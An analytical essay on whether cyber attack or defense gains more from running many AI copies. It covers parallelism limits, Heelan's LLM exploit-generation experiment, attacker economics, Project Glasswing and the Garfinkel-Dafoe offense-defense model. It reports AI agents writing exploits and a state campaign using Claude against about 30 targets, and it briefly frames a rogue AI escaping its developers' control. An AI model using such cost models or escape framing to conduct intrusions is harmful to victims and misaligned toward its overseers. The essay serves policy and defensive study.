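# Whether attack or defense gains more from running many copies of an AI

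## What it means for attack or defense work to be split among many AI copies

A company that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it at once, each doing a separate piece of work, so whoever controls more computing power has, in effect, a larger workforce. In computer security, attackers could use thousands of copies to look for a way into other people's systems, and defenders could use thousands to find the same weaknesses, repair them and watch for intruders. People disagree about which side would gain more. Some expect attackers to, because they can search many targets and need only one opening. Others expect defenders to, once they have enough labor to cover nearly every opening, and still others think the answer varies by task. Most of the evidence concerns software.

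### Computing power as a supply of labor

An instance, or copy, is one running session of an AI model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and thousands of instances can use the same weights at once, each with its own instructions and its own record of what it has done. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that new instances can start with identical weights and context, and can share code and experiment logs, without years of education or onboarding.

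Inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model, determines how many copies can work and for how long. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips, which the developer can then use to run it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that these chips could run "millions" of copies at once.

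*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates how many human workers OpenAI's 2025 hardware could match. It starts with an estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal that of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 often needed more tokens than a person for the same work. It typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a human an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. The interval is so wide that the estimate is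 best read as a demonstration of the method.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that the world's capacity to run AI models more than triples each year. A report from October 2026, summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. An agent is an instance that uses tools and works through many steps by itself. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI systems, now rates hardware by how many agents it can serve at once per megawatt of power.

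An operator can use compute to run more instances, or to raise the run budget (the compute a single instance may use on one task) so that each instance can think longer or take more steps. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that if performance comes to rely on more inference compute, each copy needs more of it and fewer copies can run at the same time. A stock of chips that supports 10,000 instances at one budget supports about 1,000 at ten times that budget. So a test in which an AI breaks into more systems on a larger run budget is not by itself evidence about what more copies would do.

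### What extra copies can buy

Someone with extra copies can complete more tasks in a day, finish one task sooner, or raise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. These benefits follow different rules, though people often call them all "scaling".

The simplest use of many copies is to complete more tasks. If the tasks are independent, twice as many copies complete twice as many, and Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* builds this assumption into its model of the economy. Trammell objects that in research, two teams that do the same work produce only one result, because a second copy of the same blueprint adds almost nothing. Security work includes both situations. A thousand copies do a thousand useful jobs if each installs a fix on a different machine, but only one if they all read the same program and report the same flaw.

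*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, uses two results from computing to distinguish doing more tasks from doing each task faster. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a job that can't be divided limits how much sooner extra processors can finish it. John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors can take on more work in the same time. Gustafson's point applies to a defender with 10,000 separate bugs to fix, while Amdahl's applies to a defender with one bug to fix by tonight.

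### Many attempts at one goal

Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 copies and 99.3% with 500. Many weak attempts can therefore be dangerous, but they can also be useful to someone looking for bugs in their own code.

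The formula holds for independent attempts, whose outcomes do not affect one another, but identical copies share blind spots. If a model cannot recognize a certain kind of flaw, its 500th copy will miss it for the same reason as the first. In a made-up set of programs, each try succeeds 2% of the time on half the programs and never on the other half, for an average of 1%. If every program had that average 1% chance, 100 tries per program would break into 63% of them, and 500 tries would break into 99.3%. With the split, the figures are 43% and 50%, and more copies cannot raise the share above 50% because half the programs never give way.

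Measurements on ordinary programming show the same shortfall. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one try at each, and 56% with 250 tries at each. If every issue had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each independent try, 250 tries would have fixed practically all of them. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) suggests that the shortfall could come from a mix of easy and difficult problems or from correlation between tries. It finds that its predictions match the data, but acknowledges that many other models could produce the same curve.

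*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures more directly what copies share, using models that make rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. By the usual formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) with ρ as the correlation, 30 such answers carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. That figure applies to averages of estimates and would greatly understate the value of extra tries in break-ins, where one success is enough. More usefully for security, the study found that answers varied independently around the model's typical answer to each question, but that the typical answer was off. For break-ins, this suggests that the attempts formula could be roughly right for one target with its own p, but badly wrong when an average p from a benchmark is applied to every target.

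Using different models helps somewhat. In *Shared Item-Level Error*, the correlation fell to 0.591 when the two answers came from different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more in their mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are individually accurate, which would make a mixed team less valuable as models improve. The two studies conflict on whether related models share more mistakes, since *Shared Item-Level Error* could not distinguish models of the same family from any others. Trammell describes today's lack of variety as a severe limitation, but he expects developers eventually to make AI teams more varied than human ones by fine-tuning the copies differently or letting them learn from different experience.

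Somebody also has to be able to tell which of the 500 attempts worked. *Large Language Monkeys* found that extra tries led to better results where a program could check the answers automatically, as in coding and formal proofs. When the system picked an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the gains levelled off beyond several hundred tries. An attempted break-in is usually easy to check, because it either opens the system or doesn't, and defenders testing their own software can use the same check. A proposed repair is harder to judge, because it has to stop the attack without breaking anything else.

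### One job, finished sooner

Some steps cannot start until an earlier one ends, however many instances are free. These are serial steps. If they make up a share s of the time that one copy would need for the whole job, then n copies finish it faster by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up from running many copies is limited by the job's serial share, the part that can't be split among them. If a ten-day job has a serial share of 20%, two days of it are serial and copies can split the other eight. Ten copies cut the eight days to 0.8, so the job takes 2.8 days, which is 3.6 times as fast. A hundred copies cut the total to just over two days. The job always takes at least two days, however many copies run, so the speed-up can't exceed 5. The limit is 20 for a serial share of 5% and 2 for a serial share of 50%.

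Faster thinking does not always shorten the serial part. Trammell observes that extra compute lets researchers run more experiments in parallel but does not shorten any single experiment. Faster thinking also does not shorten a software test that has to run for a week to show that nothing leaks or crashes.

Amdahl's law also assumes that coordination takes no time, so it gives only an upper limit on the speed-up. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five instances with twenty small programming jobs. In some versions eighteen of the jobs were independent, and in others sixteen depended on one another. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single instance. When the instances divided the work among themselves, the median team worked only 0.88 times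 as fast as a single instance. They overwrote each other's files and began jobs whose prerequisites did not exist yet. On the most serial work, the preassigned teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single instance for a speed-up of 1.13.

Coordinating 5,000 instances is probably harder than coordinating five. If every instance can message every other, five instances form 10 possible pairs and a thousand form 499,500. A central coordinator avoids most of those connections but can become a bottleneck. Some of the overhead seems to come from poor engineering, though. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of it to workers having to rediscover what the coordinator already knew, and to the extra work of reconciling their results. The paper's system splits a stage of the work only when the time saved exceeds that overhead, and it finished 2.6 times as fast as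 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Dividing work among agents can also lower its quality. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams given the same total compute. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, the best team arrangement beat a single agent by 80.8%. On a planning task where each move constrained the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

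### The work on each side

An attack on a computer system usually runs in this order:

1. Choosing targets, whether organizations, machines or widely used programs.
2. Finding a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. It is a zero-day if the attacker knows it and the defender has not yet found it.
3. Building an exploit, the code or procedure that makes use of the flaw.
4. Entering a live system with it.
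5. Moving through the network from the first machine to the ones that matter.
6. Staying, which means keeping access through restarts, password changes and searches.

Defense has a longer list:

1. Finding the flaw.
2. Checking the report, to see whether the flaw is real and how serious it is.
3. Writing the fix.
4. Testing it.
5. Releasing it.
6. Installing it on every machine that runs the software. Many of these belong to people who had no part in writing the fix.
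7. Watching for intruders.
8. Responding when one gets in.

Remediation covers all the steps on the defenders' list from checking the report to installing the fix. Defenders keep watch all the time, without waiting for any of these steps.

The attempts formula and Amdahl's law both apply to attackers and defenders alike. Both sides search for flaws and can use many attempts to find them. Both also face steps that must happen in order: an intruder must enter a network before moving through it, and a fix must exist before anyone can install it. Either side can run many of these sequences in parallel, against a thousand networks or on a thousand flaws.

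### Three questions that look like one

The question of whether attack or defense gains more from many copies of an AI can mean at least three things, and an answer that is right for one can be wrong for the others.

The question can mean which task gains more from one added copy, with everything else held fixed. The answer depends heavily on how many copies are already at work. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of breaking in, the first adds a full percentage point to the overall chance of a break-in, the 101st adds about 0.37 points, and the 501st adds less than 0.01. The gains may also be in different units, since an extra copy may raise an attacker's probability of success but save a defender days or repair more machines. Comparing them requires a common measure, such as the chance that an attack succeeds before the fix is in place.

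The question can also mean which side gains more when both sides' AI labor grows by the same factor. This happens when AI labor gets cheaper for everybody, and Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by about 47% per quarter. Each side's work changes what is left for the other, so adding up the gains on separate tasks won't answer the question. For example, attackers can't find a flaw that defenders have already fixed everywhere. The main argument that defense gains more rests on a model in which both sides search for the same flaws.

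The remaining meaning concerns which side gains when one is far larger than the other. People who worry about a rogue AI, a system that acts outside anyone's authority and against the interests of its developers or users, often have this in mind, since such a system might start with little compute and face a coalition of companies, governments and software projects with a great deal. How much a hundredfold advantage helps depends on the type of work. If each copy makes an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, going from 10 copies to 1,000 raises the chance that at least one succeeds from under 10% to more than 99.9%. If the copies split a single job and 20% of the work has to be done in sequence, the same increase makes the job only about 1.4 times as fast.

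## The case that attack gains more from extra copies

Long before anyone could run copies of an AI, security specialists thought that attackers had the easier job. Healey (2016), in *Defense At Hyperscale*, quotes a 1991 US government report: an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability, while the defender has to counter all of them. People who expect attackers to gain more from AI add that copies provide cheap labor. Much of an attacker's work consists of separate attempts, so an attacker can divide them among as many copies as the budget allows and ignore the failed attempts.

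An attacker can also spread those tries over thousands of targets, which avoids much of the trouble with shared blind spots. Suppose again that half of all programs give way on 2% of tries and half never do. One try at each of 10,000 such programs yields about 100 break-ins, the same average as if every program had a 1% chance. A thief who will take money from anyone doesn't care which programs gave way, but a defender responsible for one program cares whether that one did.

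Failure usually harms an attacker less than it harms a defender. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, point out that an attacker can rerun or adjust a failed attack, and that an attack which fails on one system may work on another. A defender's bad fix can break the system it was meant to protect. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) cites the faulty CrowdStrike security update that grounded airlines in 2024. Attackers can therefore start using AI tools while defenders still consider them too unreliable, although a failed attempt can give an attacker away.

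Attackers don't need permission. A defender with a finished fix has to persuade the people who maintain the program to accept it, and then persuade the owners of the machines to install it. An attacker's copies can start each step as soon as the previous one works, and a program can often check whether a step worked.

### Heelan's experiment

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan described an experiment with this kind of checkable work in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He built agents on two large language models (LLMs), Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and had them write exploits for a zero-day flaw in QuickJS, which runs JavaScript programs. Another of his agents had discovered the flaw, and nobody had published an exploit for it. The agents produced over 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios with different protections and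 goals. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

Heelan allowed each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a run of that length cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. Most of the challenges took less than an hour. The hardest took a GPT-5.2 agent 50 million tokens and just over three hours. That run cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel, so he puts the cost of the solution at about $150.

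He argues that a state or criminal group's ability to develop exploits, break into networks and stay there will soon depend on its token throughput (the number of tokens it can process over time) and no longer on how many hackers it employs. He concludes that people should prepare for this change.

According to Heelan, tokens can become the only limit on a task if two conditions are met. First, an agent must be able to search the possible solutions without human help, which takes a place to work, suitable tools and enough ability to make sensible choices. Second, it must be able to verify its solution quickly and accurately without human help. Exploit writing meets both conditions. An attacker can run the target program on their own machine, and a simple test can show whether the exploit made the program do something it shouldn't be able to do.

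The experiment is good evidence about writing exploits but weaker evidence about whole intrusions. QuickJS is about a tenth the size of the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and much simpler. The exploits also relied on known gaps in the protections. Heelan distinguishes work an agent can do offline from work inside someone else's network, where one wrong action can expose the agent and end the search. Getting in, moving between machines, keeping access and stealing data all involve some live work, and he says his experiments provide less information about these steps. He suggests watching whether companies can automate the work of the engineers who keep large computer systems running, because those engineers can also make mistakes that can't be undone.

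The experiment also does not separate the value of extra copies from the value of a larger token budget per run. Solving the hardest scenario took more than the usual 30 million tokens in a single run, so extra copies with the usual budget might never have solved it.

### When a low success rate pays

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an older paper on the economics of cybercrime, distinguishes between scalable and targeted attacks. A scalable attack, such as sending the same fraudulent email to a million people, costs about the same however many people it reaches. A targeted attack, such as one that involves studying a single company for a month, requires effort for each victim. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they have to choose victims who are worth much more than average.

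Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express an attacker's choice as a simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million users, but not a thousand times less. Attackers have therefore mostly ignored obscure software, even though much of it is badly protected. If AI makes exploits cheap enough, obscure programs become worth attacking.

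AI could also raise the profit per victim by reading the files on each machine and working out what the owner would pay most to recover or keep private. Carlini and colleagues tested part of this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A language model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool, with a smaller share of false positives. But running the cheapest models over the emails cost $60 to $100, against $1.50 for the conventional tool, so in 2025 the better results were not always worth the extra cost.

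Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply this economics to parallel agents in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They write that for more than a decade, the shortage of skilled people limited attackers to rich targets or generic automated attacks, and defenders came to assume that nobody could afford to tailor an attack to every victim. Agents undermine that assumption because they can adapt to unfamiliar systems and work on thousands of them at once. The paper's attacker is a technically capable criminal who wants as much money as possible from a large population of victims and is short mainly of human labor. Such a criminal doesn't need an agent as good as an expert hacker, only one cheap enough that a few successes pay for all the failures.

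If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the attacker spends an average of c/p per success and breaks even when a success brings in that much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human specialist costs $20,000 per target and gets into 20% of them. Each success costs $100,000, so only rich targets are worth attacking. An agent that costs $5 per target and gets into 0.5% of them is forty times less likely to succeed, but each success costs only $1,000. Against 10,000 targets, the attacker spends $50,000 and can expect about 50 successes. If each brings in $1,500, the attacker takes in $75,000, for a profit of $25,000.

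The average cost of a successful attack, c/p, does not depend on the number of copies. Cheaper and better models make an attempt profitable by lowering that cost, and extra copies let the attacker make more attempts in the same time. If each attempt takes an hour, one copy needs more than a year to try 10,000 targets, while 100 copies need about four days. But if a success brought in only $900, less than its average cost, the attacker would lose money faster with extra copies.

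In October 2025, Anthropic ran agents against 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, with no known vulnerabilities. The GPT-5 agent found two new flaws and produced exploits worth $3,694 in simulation. Its model fees were $3,476, so the run slightly more than broke even, at a cost of $1.22 per contract and a success rate of 0.07%. Two successes are too few for a reliable rate. But if prices fell by the 47% per quarter that Epoch AI estimates, the same run would cost less than $300 a year later. Smart contracts are also an unusually easy case for the attacker, because a successful exploit delivers the money directly.

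Tests on past thefts from smart contracts give very different success rates. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), five agents each had up to six hours on each of 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the best agent scored 43.7% on exploiting 200 past incidents, at $2.39 per case. The studies used different incidents and test conditions, which may explain some of the gap.

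Neither result can be used directly as p in the formula. Huang and colleagues used only contracts that thieves had already exploited, but a real attacker also pays to search contracts with no usable flaw. And 110 failures don't rule out a profitable success rate. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, all 110 would still fail about a third of the time.

Attackers also pay for more than model fees. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) stresses that criminals who prey on ordinary internet users have limited gains and real costs, and must make a profit on average. Zhuo and colleagues say each additional target costs almost nothing, but small costs matter when nearly every attempt fails. In the invented example, spending another $3 per target on equipment or on collecting the money would turn the $25,000 profit into a $5,000 loss.

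### The end of attacker scarcity

*Offense at Scale, by Irregular*, uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the old assumption that there are too few skilled attackers to seriously threaten many targets at once. A badly defended software company with 50 employees may face little risk from expert intruders because such intruders have more valuable targets. Large companies also benefit because they can plan for a limited number of serious attempts. If AI takes over the steps that used to require rare experts, attackers can target small companies too, and large ones have to defend more of their systems at the same time. Zhuo and colleagues add that attackers could use small, barely maintained systems as a way into more important ones.

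Irregular is a security company, so it has a commercial interest in customers taking this threat seriously. Its main example is an expert-level codebreaking task from its own tests, and it gives no count of real attacks. It also argues that AI can change the economics without carrying out a whole intrusion, because speeding up the hardest steps is enough. That is true only up to a point. If a person still has to spend a day on each intrusion, ten people can manage about 50 in a working week, however many copies help them prepare.

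Project Glasswing provides some evidence that attackers are short of labor. Anthropic launched this program in April 2026 to give large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. These companies then began to publish many more vulnerabilities. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares them with large companies outside China that did not yet have access. Relative to that group, the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds at the Glasswing companies, roughly in line with the number of flaws they published, but the number that attackers used did not measurably change.

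Mosk notes that we would expect this if attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws with the best expected return. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in attacks, though they can rule out a doubling. Attackers had no access to Mythos during the study. If a lack of labor limited them, copies of a similar model could remove that limit.

Criminals might still be slow to use agents. Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that real intrusions require stealth and discipline, and that attackers may not trust unpredictable tools. They answer that many earlier criminal tools, such as ready-made phishing kits, were also unreliable at first and made money anyway. The comparison is reasonable for cheap attacks on many victims but less convincing for a spy who has one chance to enter a particular network.

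### Defenders can search too

Defenders can also use many copies to search for flaws. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes this point about "tireless parallel search" and the other abilities that help attackers, though it warns that AI tools are still difficult to use safely in live systems. A software maker can run a thousand copies on its own code, starting before it releases the program. Both of Heelan's conditions hold in this case, because the copies can search offline and use the same automatic check as an attacker's.

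Zhuo and colleagues accept this. They want defenders to build attacking agents inside closed test environments, and they expect the same abilities to help defenders fix flaws sooner. Guo and colleagues say the overlap favors attackers, because attackers can reuse tools made for defense. But if both sides can use the same tool for the same search, the overlap alone doesn't favor either side.

Project Glasswing shows that defenders can use such a tool to find vulnerabilities. Before getting Mythos, each company published an average of about 4 vulnerabilities a month that its own staff had found. Afterwards, the average was 32. Mosk estimates that total disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese technology companies, which could not use the model. Because attackers didn't have Mythos either, the study can't show which side would gain more if both had it.

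Attackers can still gain an advantage in the search itself. An attacker with thousands of possible targets can look for organizations that never checked their own systems, perhaps because they couldn't afford the best models. Guo and colleagues also hypothesize that the two sides may find different flaws because AI models' outputs are partly random. If a program has 100 flaws, and defenders find 90 while attackers independently find 20, about two of the attackers' 20 will be among the ten that defenders missed. This advantage shrinks as defenders search more thoroughly. If defenders found 99, the attackers would have only a one-in-five chance of finding the remaining flaw.

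When both sides find the same flaw, the attacker has to build an exploit and use it, while the defender has to finish fixing the flaw, which can take much longer. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports evidence against a general advantage for attackers, from contests in which AI agents attacked and defended the same machines under the same conditions. But those contests left out the delays organizations face when they install fixes, which are central to the case for attack.

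These delays can mean that extra copies help attackers more, even when both sides search faster by the same factor. Suppose an attacker would need 100 days to find a flaw and one day to exploit it, while the defender would need 60 days to find it and 30 days to install a fix. The defender would finish on day 90, before the attack on day 101. If both sides then run enough copies to search ten times as fast, but the later steps take as long as before, the attacker finds the flaw on day 10 and strikes on day 11. The defender finds it on day 6 but doesn't have the fix in place until day 36. The attack succeeds only because the fix takes so long to install. If installation took one day, the defender would finish on day 7, in time to stop the attack.

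## The case that defense gains more once there is enough labor

People who expect defense to gain more from AI argue that attackers gain less from searching for flaws when defenders have already found most of the same ones. A program has a limited number of flaws, so defenders with enough labor could find nearly all of them and leave attackers almost nothing to discover. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used this idea to model what happens when both sides' effort grows. They wrote before language models could find flaws, but they expected AI to multiply the number each side could find.

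### The model

The model treats everyone with an interest in fixing the software as a single defender. The software has N flaws. The attacker spends effort A on finding them and the defender spends effort D, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

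Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers, since nobody can find more than N flaws. The formula multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the chance that the defender has missed any one of them. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, it gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
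| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Both sides put in equal effort in every row, yet increasing that effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When both are at 10, one more unit of effort brings the attacker 0.9 zero-days, because the defender has missed 90% of the flaws. One more unit from the defender removes only 0.1, because the attacker probably hasn't found that flaw. At 90 the figures are reversed, and at 50 they are equal, which is why zero-days peak there. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

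The effect of cheaper AI labor depends on how much effort the two sides start with. If both sides increase their effort tenfold, from 5 to 50, the expected number of zero-days rises from 4.75 to 25. If they instead go from 10 to 100, it falls from 9 to zero.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also measure the balance by how much effort the attacker needs to reach a given result. If the defender has found D of N flaws, the attacker needs an effort of N/(N − D) to expect one zero-day. With 100 flaws, that effort is 2 when the defender has found 50, 10 when the defender has found 90, and 100 when the defender has found 99. Going from 90 to 99 takes the defender 10% more effort but multiplies the effort the attacker needs by ten.

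### When one side is larger

Suppose the defender spends r times as much as the attacker, so that D = rA. Until one side runs out of flaws to find, the attacker can expect

A × (1 − rA/N)

zero-days. This is highest when A = N/(2r), at which point the defender has found half the flaws, and the maximum is N/(4r). With 100 flaws, an attacker outnumbered ten to one does best at an effort of 5 against 50, and can then expect 2.5 zero-days. At 10 against 100, the attacker can expect none.

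Even 2.5 zero-days could be enough for a serious attack. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four in Windows. The model also favors the attacker when the attacker is larger. With more than twice the defender's effort, the attacker finds every flaw before reaching the peak predicted by N/(4r), so the formula no longer applies. An attacker with ten times the defender's effort can reach 90 zero-days out of 100 flaws.

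### What has to be true for defense to win

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together sufficient, though not necessary, for growth to favor attack and then defense:

- Local defense superiority: an attack achieves almost nothing at a point that the defender has fully covered. In the software model, a flaw that both sides find does not become a zero-day.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of effort, the defender fully covers every point.
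- Gap exploitation: at some lower level, the attacker can do real damage at one or more points that the defender has covered less well.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, but achieves something if it succeeds at even one point.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to hold the whole border. In 1940 the German army went around the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the French defense would have done better if France and Germany had both had twice the resources.

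Missile defense probably doesn't meet the saturation condition, because adding defensive missiles never lets a ship stop nearly every attack. Each one has some chance of missing, and a ship can't fill the sky with them because they would interfere with one another. If each side fires the same number and a defensive missile stops its target 80% of the time, an average of two attacking missiles get through out of ten, and 20 out of 100, so adding missiles to both sides helps the attacker at every scale. The case for defense in software therefore depends on whether defenders can cover nearly everything.

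The software model also makes the simplifying assumptions that the flaws one side finds are uncorrelated with those the other finds, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe examine each assumption in an appendix and report that reasonable changes, such as allowing for correlated discoveries and diminishing returns, leave the basic mechanism intact. They add that, in the long run, defenders must find flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

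Diminishing returns do increase the effort needed to reach saturation. Suppose each 100 units of effort uncovers 63% of the remaining flaws. If both sides make equal effort, the expected number of zero-days still peaks at 25, but 100 units on each side leave about 23, compared with none in the simple model. Getting below five takes about 300 units on each side.

Correlation between the two sides' searches helps the defender, because the attacker's zero-days are the flaws it finds that the defender doesn't. If each side independently finds 50 of 100 flaws, about 25 will be the same, leaving the attacker with about 25 zero-days. If the searches are similar enough that 40 are the same, the attacker has only ten. The blind spots that identical copies share make extra attempts less useful to an attacker, and they also help defenders here. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might find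 more similar flaws than people do, so they called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

However, an attacker can try to avoid the overlap. *Fuzzing*, an older technique, runs a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay, attackers search the parts of programs that defenders are known not to fuzz. Similarly, they could search with a different AI model from the one defenders use.

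### Rescorla's objection

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had reached a much less hopeful conclusion from records of flaws published up to 2003. He argued that defenders rarely find the flaws that attackers would go on to find, so fixing the ones they do find does little to reduce the number attackers can use. Publishing a fix also does harm, because it tells attackers about the flaw while many machines still have it.

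He expressed the choice as an inequality. Let p be the chance that a malicious hacker would rediscover the flaw, C_priv the damage from secret use before the public learns of it, and C_pub the damage afterwards. Disclosing the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret use does a quarter as much damage as public use, p has to exceed 80%.

Rescorla couldn't observe p directly, but he reasoned that if people were using up the supply of flaws, they should find new ones at a declining rate. He found no clear decline in any of the four operating systems he studied, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Even with assumptions that favored a decline, his best case was that people find half of a program's flaws in about two and a half years, and he could not rule out that the supply was constant. But he had no separate measure of how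 hard people were searching, so extra effort could have hidden a shrinking supply.

Garfinkel and Dafoe reply that their model matches Rescorla's conclusion when effort is low. If the defender has found 5% of the flaws, there is only a 5% chance that a given flaw the attacker finds is among them, and at that level more effort on both sides favors the attacker. They disagree with him about what happens as effort keeps growing.

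Later measurements suggest that the chance of two parties finding the same software bug was still low in the 2010s. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and estimated that 12.7% had been found by more than one party. Its figure for Google's Chrome browser was 10.8%, but a follow-up in Lawfare, *What You See Is What You Get*, lowered that to between 6% and 9%. In the model, when both sides put in equal effort, increasing that effort starts to favor the defender only once the chance of overlap passes 50%. The comparison is rough because the data cover only reported bugs, and attackers don't report theirs.

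*Vulnerabilities and exploits* argues that labor was so scarce relative to the amount of code that attackers and defenders each searched only a small part of it and seldom looked in the same place. Fuzzing did not solve this because it takes a lot of work to set up, and much critical software still gets little fuzzing. AI is easier to apply broadly, so the essay predicts that defenders will move from sparse to dense search for the first time.

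### Large defenders and high stakes

Another argument for defense is about catching intruders and does not depend on a limited supply of flaws. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that attackers have to deceive while defenders have to detect, and that AI is much better at detection. Organizations with more to lose tend to have larger networks, which produce more data for detection models. Models tend to improve with more data, so he expects automation to help defenders most where the stakes are highest. Attackers in those cases need original and stealthy methods, which he thinks language models handle badly. He calls the result an "Automation Gap" that widens as the stakes rise.

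Maschmeyer's evidence includes a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in 2025, in which Anthropic's Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tasks against about 30 targets but succeeded against only a few. Most of the tools used in the campaign were already public, so well-equipped defenders could recognize them. That success rate is poor for a spy with one particular target, but a thief could still profit from it. Maschmeyer therefore expects AI to greatly help cybercriminals attack small organizations that can't afford advanced defenses.

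The claim about what models do badly is the weakest part of the argument. Maschmeyer expects AI to help attackers less as they move from finding flaws to writing exploits and manipulating systems. But *Vulnerabilities and exploits* describes Mythos, the Project Glasswing model, as very good at writing exploits for real targets, a task at which earlier models had basically failed. The UK AI Security Institute also confirmed that Mythos could carry out multi-stage network attacks by itself, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Neither result shows that Mythos can hide from a well-run security team, and Maschmeyer's argument depends most on its being unable to do so.

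He says his prediction holds only if both sides adopt AI, the technology does not change fundamentally, and defenders patch the flaws they find. He adds that attackers may still win if patching stays slow.

### A found flaw is not a fixed flaw

The software model leaves out patching. In it, a flaw stops counting as a possible zero-day as soon as the defender finds it. This fits the definition of a zero-day, but an attacker can use a known flaw on any machine that still has it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) restates the result more carefully, allowing the attacker to use any flaw that the defender has not "identified and fixed". If a defender finds all 100 flaws but fixes only 60, an attacker can still use the other 40.

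Finding vulnerabilities is already far ahead of fixing them. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* charts Anthropic's figures for Project Glasswing, from 23,019 finds to 88 published advisories. Another 1,006 vulnerabilities had yet to receive a patch, and reviewing the reports took a huge amount of human work. Copies may be able to share some of this work, but adding labor only to the search would not produce the protection that the model predicts.

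Some flaws may never be fixed, because many industrial and household devices rarely receive updates and some can't be updated at all. Cunningham, in deliberately loose notes on the economics of attack and defense, distinguishes holes that defenders can plug from holes they can only watch. Better search on both sides favors defense if defenders can plug the holes, because eventually there are none left. If they can only watch them, he expects better search to favor attack, because each new hole takes up more of the defenders' limited attention.

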